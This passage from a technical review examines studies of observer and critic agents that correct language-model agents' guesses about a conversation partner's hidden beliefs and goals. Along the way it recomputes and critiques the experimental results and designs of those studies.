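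A pipeline could collect seven revised guesses about the partner and keep the most common one. If each revision independently had a 30% chance of spoiling a right guess, a majority would be wrong only about 13% of the time. But voting also makes a repair less likely when each revision succeeds less than half the time. If each revision had a 40% chance of repairing a wrong guess, a majority would be right about 29% of the time, and the most common guess would be right somewhat more often if the wrong guesses were spread over several states. With majority voting, the initial accuracy at which repairs and spoiled guesses balance would rise from 57% to about 70%.

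Revisions by the same model are not independent, though. If an observer sends the same false alarm to all seven copies of an agent, many of them may accept it. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, which is easy for numbers but harder for sentences about what someone believes.

### When the agent ignores or reshapes the advice

Advice can also change before it enters a dialogue. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) studied agents that interrupt a group so that its members reconsider their assumptions, without giving them the answer. They presented a short version at AAMAS 2026, a multi-agent systems conference.

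One of their tasks uses the Wason selection task. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and has to find the smallest set it must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. An intervention agent might correctly suggest turning over the odd number without adding that the 4 should not be turned over. The group could then choose A, 7 and 4, which is wrong.

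Nath and colleagues describe this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state *s* chooses an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. The modified version adds a step in which someone else can change the action before it takes effect. In simplified notation, let *O*(*x* | *s*) be the probability that the intervention agent sends message *x*, and *C*(*y* | *s*, *x*) the probability that the group turns it into *y*. The probability that *y* enters the conversation is

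*P*(*y* | *s*) = Σₓ *O*(*x* | *s*) *C*(*y* | *s*, *x*)

The theorem concerns common training methods that learn from pairs of better and worse responses, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). These methods find the best policy for a world in which messages take effect unchanged. They leave out *C*, so this guarantee no longer holds when listeners change what they hear.

An observer that ignores *C* may choose the wrong feedback. Suppose that, if the recruiter complied, telling it to drop the allowance and talk about friends would be worth 1, and telling it to ask what makes the move difficult would be worth 0.7. If the recruiter follows the blunt instruction 30% of the time and the gentler one 80% of the time, and ignored advice is worth nothing, their expected values are 0.3 and 0.56.

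To test the idea, Nath and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B as an intervention agent in six ways. One of the training methods, FAAF, was designed for such interventions and compares better and worse ones both with and without a description of the group's disagreement. Each version of the agent took part in 50 group conversations per task, with separate copies of GPT-4o-mini playing the group members. The members could use the agent's advice as they liked in one condition, and were prompted to acknowledge it but not act on it in the other. The table gives the share of correct solutions to the card puzzle.

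| Training method | Free to use the advice | Told not to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Imitation of expert dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 35.2% | 39.1% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% |

FAAF came first in both conditions, but with four of the six methods, the groups solved more puzzles when their prompt told them not to act on the advice. Nath and colleagues take FAAF's result as a sign that it works well even when groups resist its advice, since later interventions can make up for ignored ones. The results could also mean that these small models often gave poor advice and that groups did better when they didn't follow it. Every group had an intervention agent, so the experiment can't show whether having one helped.

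The reported standard errors of about 1 percentage point also understate the uncertainty in the differences. With 50 separate groups, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points. The smaller figure presumably comes from treating turns or speakers within a conversation as independent.

On a second task, in which groups of three work out the weights of coloured blocks, FAAF had a larger lead when the groups were told not to act on the advice. After a correction for errors, its groups agreed on 7.8 facts, compared with 5.3 for DPO, the next best. When groups were free to use the advice, DPO led slightly, with 4.9 facts to FAAF's 4.6.

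The card puzzle also shows why uptake is a poor measure of success. Groups advised by the PPO agent changed their minds most often when they were free to use the advice, with 32.2% of members switching their view of at least one card from one turn to the next, but they improved least on their members' initial answers. FAAF's groups changed their minds less often (27.0%) and improved most. An observer that tracked only how often the role-playing agent revised its guess could mistake a high *v* for a high *u*.

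### Repairs and losses in reading a partner

No known study reports both *r* and *m* for an agent's inferences about its partner's beliefs, desires or priorities. The closest is *MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026), in which the agents infer a diagnosis instead. It simulates the training of psychotherapists, with language models as the patient, the trainee and an experienced mentor.

Each patient has major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or borderline personality disorder, and reveals personal details gradually. After a 31-turn conversation, the trainee chooses one of these three diagnoses or schizophrenia. The mentor, which sees only the transcript, scores the trainee's technique, comments on strengths and weaknesses and asks a question for reflection. The trainee can then change its diagnosis. Rizzi and colleagues ran 2,100 sessions, 300 for each of seven combinations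 of model and medium (text or speech).

| Patient's disorder | Right before feedback | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Major depression | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 65.3% | 82.6% |

The results follow the pattern the formula predicts, with the largest gain where trainees had been wrong most often. The table also gives lower limits on the two rates. For borderline patients, feedback must have repaired at least half of the wrong diagnoses, because only 34.7% of diagnoses had been wrong and the share of right ones rose by 17.3 points. For depressed patients, feedback must have spoiled at least 9% of the right diagnoses, and many of the trainees who went wrong changed their diagnosis to anxiety. Averaged over the three disorders, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.7%.

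Accuracy rose in five of the seven combinations and fell in the two that used the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B. This model changed 12% to 16% of its correct diagnoses after feedback, compared with 4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and almost none for the larger models. Rizzi and colleagues attribute the losses to deference, meaning that a weak model treats feedback as an instruction to change its answer.

The mentor may be equally to blame. The same model played both mentor and trainee in all but one combination, so the weakest trainees also had the weakest mentors. Gemma-4-E2B's mentors gave their trainees average scores of 53 and 56 out of 66, whereas human therapists average 31 on the same scale. The 56 was the highest average of any model. The study can't separate *f* from *v*, but pairing a small trainee with a large mentor, and the reverse, would do so.

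It's also unclear how much the feedback contributed. The mentor commented on how the session had gone, but the design did not have it dispute the diagnosis. Rizzi and colleagues had no comparison group of trainees who gave a second diagnosis without feedback, so some of the changes, good and bad, could have come from answering the question again.

A study of beliefs and desires would need about 450 right guesses to estimate an *m* of 5% to within 2 percentage points. Estimating *r* requires wrong guesses, which are harder to collect if the agent is good. An agent that is right 90% of the time would make only about 100 wrong guesses in 1,000, so an *r* of 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. ToMMA's test scenarios would supply slightly more than 1,000 guesses.

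### What an informed observer can still get wrong

An informed observer can see the right answer, which should raise *d* and *q* and lower *f*. But it still has to compare two sentences, explain the difference and rely on the agent to make the change.

The observer can object to a guess that means the same as the assigned state, much as the judge models in the building-search study reported mismatches that weren't there. This may do little harm if the observer quotes the assigned state, because the agent will only replace one correct wording with another. It does more harm if the observer withholds the state and says only "the worry is wrong", because the agent will look for a different worry. The assigned state can also differ from what the partner said, as in the Bali example.

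An observer can identify the right state but give the wrong reason for it. It might tell the recruiter that the candidate is worried about leaving friends, "as the remark about a big move shows". The remark doesn't show that, but the recruiter could apply the same reasoning to the next candidate who says something similar. In one of the solutions that Bilal and colleagues print, the critic made a comparable mistake. It objected to a faulty argument about the angles of a triangle, but proposed an equation that would have made one angle negative. The model ignored the equation, found a valid argument and kept its answer, which was already correct, but a model more inclined to follow the critic might have used the equation.

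A model can misapply an accurate correction. In the experiment with planted errors, both models left some errors in place even when the feedback included the fix. A role-playing agent can also fail in other ways. It may add the new worry to its notes without deleting the old one, so the recruiter then discusses friends and rent together. It may record the worry correctly but answer it badly, for instance by promising that the new colleagues are friendly. Or it may say, "I know you'd hate to leave your friends," to a candidate who has never mentioned them.

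## Whether a corrected inference makes the conversation better

Suppose an observer gets the recruiter to replace "worried about rent" with "worried about leaving friends". The inferred state is now right, but the conversation may go no better, because the recruiter still has to find something useful to say about friends. The conversation may also have been going well already, if the candidate liked the housing allowance. An observer can therefore affect *state accuracy* (how closely the inferred state matches the hidden state) without affecting *dialogue quality* (how well the conversation goes by some other standard), or the other way around.

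Many papers measure only dialogue quality and treat it as evidence of understanding. ToMMA's dataset scores, for example, do not measure the persuader's guesses. *Mind or Message?* measured both, and its more accurate negotiators got only slightly better deals.

### An estimate that outscored the truth

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on SOTOPIA. One had no help, another had a running estimate of its partner's intentions, and the third received the partner's true intention at every turn. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, generated the dialogue for all three, and GPT-4o played the partner.

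GPT-4o also produces the estimate. Before the conversation, it lists three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a probability. It then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of the partner's lines. The speaker then sees the list in its prompt, along with advice that depends on a confidence score:

*C* = 1 − *H* / log *k*

Here *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *k* is the number of intentions. The score is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. A recruiter that gave "friends" 70% and three other worries 10% each would have a confidence of 0.32. An agent acts on its leading guess when its confidence is high and asks questions when it is low.

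GPT-4o scored the conversations. "Goal" is how far the agent achieved its own aim, and "overall" is the average of SOTOPIA's seven scores.

| Agent | Goal, all 90 scenarios | Overall, all 90 | Goal, 14 hard scenarios | Overall, 14 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 | about 3.02 |
| Running estimate | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 | 3.14 |
| True intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 | 3.03 |

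Xia and colleagues report that the estimate raised the overall score by 9.0% on all scenarios and 4.1% on the hard ones. The 3.02 in the table is calculated from the 4.1%. The 9.0% doesn't quite match the scores, which work out to a 10% gain. Xia and colleagues also report that scores were 0.6% and 1.7% higher with the estimate than with the truth, but the differences calculated from the scores are 2.1% and 3.6%.

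Agents given an estimate of their partner's intention scored higher overall than agents given the true intention. But the agents given the true intention came closer to their goals in both sets of scenarios, so they must have lost points elsewhere. If the overall score is a plain average, they lost about 0.8 points across the other six scores on the full set and about 1 point on the hard set.

Xia and colleagues suggest that an agent with perfect knowledge follows a fixed course, while an uncertain one explores and balances several aims. They don't report the other six scores, which include the knowledge score. An agent that already knows what its partner wants has less to find out, so it could score lower on knowledge without treating its partner any worse.

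Knowing the truth about its partner can also make an agent tactless. In one SOTOPIA scenario, a character wants to help a friend who can't pay their bills, and the friend's private goal is to keep their pride. A helper that knows this might say, "I know you don't want to look as if you're taking advantage of me," which is accurate but would embarrass the friend. If it were unsure, it would be more likely to ask how things are going.

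The two agents also differed in more than whether they had an estimate or the true intention. The agent with the estimate received a fresh analysis from a much stronger model on every turn, plus advice on when to ask and when to be bold, while the agent with the true intention received neither. A fairer test would keep the list of possible intentions and the advice but put all the probability on the true intention. The hard set has only 14 conversations, and nobody checked how often the leading guess was right, although the true intentions were available. The estimate might therefore have improved the conversations even if it was wrong.

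When an informed observer names the hidden state, the role-playing agent is in the same position as the agent with the true intention. These results suggest that it would then pursue its goal more effectively but might ask fewer questions and score lower on other measures. The observer could instead use what it knows to suggest a good question, for example by telling the recruiter to ask who the candidate would be leaving behind. That would also keep such questions in the training data. No study has compared these two kinds of feedback.

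### When the truth does help

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants instead of role-playing agents and reports a clearer benefit from accurate knowledge of a person's beliefs. Each of its 390 cases describes a user who has a problem and a mistaken belief about its cause. The assistant reads up to ten turns of the user's actions, infers the belief and the user's background, and proposes a solution.

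In one case, a Western cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water. The cook thinks the paste is a stock concentrate that needs more heat or stirring. InternLM, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it dissolve. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

Ruan and colleagues gave three models the user's true belief and background, and the models' solutions improved. All three models' solutions got worse when they received a different user's belief and background instead, so the content of the information mattered. The SOTOPIA study has no such control.

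The benefit is easy to explain when the partner's mistaken belief causes the problem. An assistant that knows a cook has confused a sauce with a stock nearly has the answer. In a negotiation or a quarrel, an agent that knows what its partner wants must still work out what to offer.

Even in these cases, better solutions don't always mean that the model understands the user better. As GPT-5 read more of the user's actions in the software problems, its solution score rose from 39.9 to 69.4, but its score for identifying the user's belief rose only from 68.4 to 70.2. Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for identifying the belief, identifying the background and solving the problem. On the cultural cases with ten turns, its solution score rose from 41.9 to 48.0, while its score for identifying the user's background fell from 28.3 to 21.8 and its score for identifying the belief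 barely changed.

### True hypotheses and useful ones

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, choose hypotheses about mental states by what happens after the agent acts on them. Their system is called ToMAgent and is unrelated to the similarly named ToM-agent and ToMMA. It makes its training data from the openings of SOTOPIA-style conversations:

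1. The model writes two hypotheses about the mental states involved, covering its own as well as its partner's.
2. It writes two possible next lines for each hypothesis, which makes four candidates.
3. A simulation continues the conversation from each candidate for up to four turns, with Qwen2.5-14B as the partner.
4. Gemini scores from 0 to 10 how far each side achieved its goal, and the system averages the two scores.
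5. The system keeps every candidate with an average of at least 9, or the best one if none reaches 9.

The model then trains on the hypotheses and lines that remain. The table shows how well it achieved its goals on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios. The same version of the model played both characters, and GPT-5-mini was the judge.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
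| Untrained, writes down mental states first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on lines only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Writing down mental states improved the dialogue of all three models even without training, and training on the selected hypotheses improved it further. But no step compares the hypotheses with what the partner wants, so the selection favors useful hypotheses whether or not they are true.

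A true hypothesis will often be useful too. If the recruiter misreads the simulated candidate and offers a housing allowance, an objection from the candidate lowers the score and the system discards the misreading. But if the candidate politely accepts, the misreading goes into the training data, and four turns may be too few for it to cause trouble. Averaging the two sides' scores also favours hypotheses that make the agent accommodating, and a generous misreading can do that better than an accurate reading.

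In one published conversation, Sophia wants to sell her friend Miles the rights to a play, and Miles's private goal is to buy them on a tight budget. Before either has spoken, the trained model playing Sophia writes that Miles values her input and is eager to discuss a production. He does want the play, but nothing supports the claim that he values her input. The guess still leads to a friendly opening, and the two go on to discuss a smaller production. An observer like ToMMA's would have asked Sophia to delete the unsupported claim, even though the guess as a whole was working well.

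The model may not have had to infer its partner's goal when it wrote the training examples. Hwang and colleagues say the context for the hypotheses included both agents' private goals, though their account of the training mentions only one goal. If the model saw both goals, it was choosing a helpful way to describe a partner whose goal it had already been given.

In their limitations section, Hwang and colleagues say that they don't aim to recover a single true mental state and that they define useful states as those that help an agent advance its goals. They nevertheless conclude that the trained model infers other people's mental states better. The closest evidence is that it writes more about its partner and less about itself. For the smallest model, statements about the partner rose from 71.9% to 78.2% of the total, but this figure counts every thought the model attributes to its partner,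 whether or not the attribution is right. The same model also failed more often by ignoring preferences its partner had expressed, although a model that understood its partner better should do this less.

ToMAgent has no observer, but its selection step could be used to train one. An observer could simulate several corrections and send the one with the best outcome. Unless someone also checked its corrections against the hidden state, it would learn to give advice that makes conversations go well, as the bargaining critics of 2023 already did.

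### A critic in a discussion without secrets

In *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2025) compared systems with a critic, with theory of mind, with both and with neither. Three GPT-4o agents, playing a technical specialist, a visionary and a realist, advised a company on how to divide $12 million among edge computing, quantum computing and blockchain. In the theory-of-mind conditions, each agent had to anticipate what another agent would argue before making its own case. The critic looked for faulty logic, unsupported claims and neglected constraints.

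A language model rated the discussions without being told which condition each came from. It scored argument quality from 1 to 5 and cohesion, which is how well the agents build on one another's points, from 1 to 3.

| Condition | Argument quality | Cohesion | Risks resolved | Changes of position per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.75 | 1.13 | 0% | 0 |
| Theory of mind | 3.15 | 2.63 | 22.5% | 1.00 |
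| Critic | 3.00 | 2.38 | 26.25% | 0.50 |
| Both | 3.43 | 2.50 | 48.75% | 1.75 |

Kostka and Chudziak conclude that the two mechanisms reinforce each other, but on most measures their effects seem to just add up. The share of risks resolved with both is exactly the sum of the shares with each alone. For argument quality, adding the separate gains of 0.40 and 0.25 to the baseline gives 3.40, and the score with both was 3.43. Cohesion was slightly lower with both than with theory of mind alone. Only changes of position exceeded the sum by much, at 1.75 compared with 1.50.

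These differences could also be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of discussions, but the cohesion scores are all consistent with averages of eight whole-number ratings, so there may have been as few as eight discussions per condition. All the discussions concerned the same investment decision, and no human rater checked the judge's ratings.

A more basic problem with applying this study to observers that correct misreadings is that its agents have no hidden states to infer. The realist's job description is enough to predict that it will talk about costs. The agents' predictions could still have served as a test, because each colleague's behavior soon showed whether the predictions were right. When both mechanisms were on, the critic was supposed to check the predictions and point out mismatches. But the study reports neither how accurate the predictions were nor whether they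 improved. It can show that a judge finds a discussion more thorough with a critic, but not whether any agent understood another better.

### Revising a guess to fit social norms

*MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of replying to a user among three agents. The first reads the conversation and a stored record of the user's preferences and emotions, and writes several hypotheses about what the user believes, wants, intends or feels. The second, the Moral Agent, rewrites each hypothesis to fit cultural norms, ethical rules and the roles of the people involved, and selects one. The third writes a reply, scores it for empathy and coherence, and can start again if the score is too low.

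The Moral Agent selects the hypothesis *h* with the highest value of

λ *P*(*h* | context) + (1 − λ) log [*P*(*h* | context) / *P*(*h*)]

The first term favours hypotheses that are likely given the conversation, and the second favours those that the conversation has made more likely. If a user says that work has been exhausting lately, "is tired" might have a probability of 0.6, up from 0.5 for any user, and "feels humiliated by a bad review" might have a probability of 0.3, up from 0.05. With λ at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores are 0.39 and 1.05, so the agent would choose the second hypothesis, although the first is twice as likely. Scoring hypotheses this way avoids bland guesses but leads to more wrong ones.

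The rewriting step departs further from accuracy. In the paper's example, the first agent infers possible romantic interest from a conversation between colleagues, and the Moral Agent reinterprets it as professional admiration. If the colleague is in love, the Moral Agent has replaced a correct inference with a wrong one. The measures used for observers would count this as a false correction, even though it may well have made the reply wiser.

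Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the rest on two kinds of task. The multiple-choice questions are about characters in short stories and have right answers. In the simulated tasks, the agent has to get something done with others, such as making an appointment or finding companions for an outing.

| Version | Multiple-choice tests | Simulated social tasks |
|---|---|---|
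| Complete system | 80.5 | 73.9 |
| Without structured hypotheses | 77.9 | 68.3 |
| Without the Moral Agent's revision | 76.7 | 70.5 |
| Without the check of the reply | 79.1 | 57.8 |
| Without the record of the user | 75.4 | 63.9 |

Removing the revision lowered the score on the questions with right answers by 3.8 points. This is some evidence that revising a guess can make it more accurate, at least for characters in stories, though the paper doesn't report how many right answers the revision made wrong. Removing the check of the reply lowered the score on those questions by only 1.4 points, the smallest drop from removing any part, but it caused the largest drop on the simulated tasks, 16.1 points.

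That check also can't replace an observer, because the same agent writes the reply and grades it, partly by whether it fits the selected hypothesis. If that hypothesis identifies the wrong worry, a kind and coherent reply to it would still pass.

### The same system with a different simulated user

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, used a simplified MetaMind as a baseline for their system, UKA. They adapted it to longer conversations by carrying its hypothesis over from one turn to the next, so the results may not hold for the original MetaMind.

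The adapted version had mixed results. On Sentient Eval, a Chinese test in which a simulated user's mood rises or falls with each reply, it raised the final mood score from 59.2 to 70.2 with the model Seed-1.6-36B but lowered it from 28.5 to 21.3 with Qwen3-32B. On ESConv, a set of English support conversations, it raised the success rate for three models and lowered it for the fourth.

The gain with Seed-1.6-36B also depended on which model simulated the user. With DeepSeek-V3 in the main test, the adapted MetaMind scored 11 points higher than an ordinary prompt. With Claude Opus 4.6, the same agents scored 49.0, slightly below the 50.2 that Seed-1.6-36B achieved with an ordinary prompt. A simulated user's mood partly reflects the kinds of replies that simulator responds well to, so an observer tuned to one simulator could fail with another.

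Xu and colleagues also compared UKA's inferences with the hidden state, which few of these studies do. UKA keeps several hypotheses about what the user needs, two in this test, and gives each a probability. Three annotators read the simulated user's real instructions and picked the hypothesis that better matched those instructions. UKA had given that hypothesis the higher probability between 65.3% and 85.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Both hypotheses could have been wrong, so the test doesn't show how good the better one was. But it required only 40 dialogues per model, so this kind of comparison is practical.

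UKA's dialogue scores would have been a poor guide to those inferences, because the scores depended more on knowing what to say to people in distress than on working out what a particular person needed. Removing everything that models the user lowered its score on Sentient Eval from 82.9 to 79.2, while removing its store of advice on how to respond lowered it to 70.5.

### Scoring the guess and the dialogue separately

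Each of these designs answers a different question about an observer.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Running estimate compared with the truth (Xia and colleagues) | Whether information about the partner changes the dialogue | Whether the estimate was right |
| Selection by simulated outcome (Hwang and colleagues) | Which hypotheses lead to good conversations | Whether those hypotheses are true |
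| Critic switched on and off (Kostka and Chudziak) | What a critic adds to a discussion | Whether it corrects a misreading |
| Revision switched on and off (MetaMind) | What a second pass adds to answers and to interactions | How many right guesses about a live partner it spoils |

A better judge would not fill these gaps, because a judge that reads only the transcript has the same evidence as the agent. A misreading that seemed plausible to the agent will probably seem plausible to the judge. If the candidate answers the offer of a housing allowance with "That's generous, thank you," the exchange looks like a success even if the agent misread the candidate. A transcript judge will miss the misreadings that leave no trace in the text, which are the ones that most need an observer.

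An experiment could measure both the accuracy of the inference and the quality of the conversation by giving the role-playing agent one of four notes about its partner, identical in format and advice but describing different hidden states: the agent's own guess, the guess after the observer's correction, the true state, or the state of a different partner. One group of raters would compare the first two notes with the true state, and another would score the dialogues without seeing the notes. If dialogues with the true state were no better than those with another partner's, accuracy would not matter for that task, and even a perfect observer could not improve the conversation by correcting the guess. If the true state helped but the corrected guess did not, the problem would be the observer's corrections.
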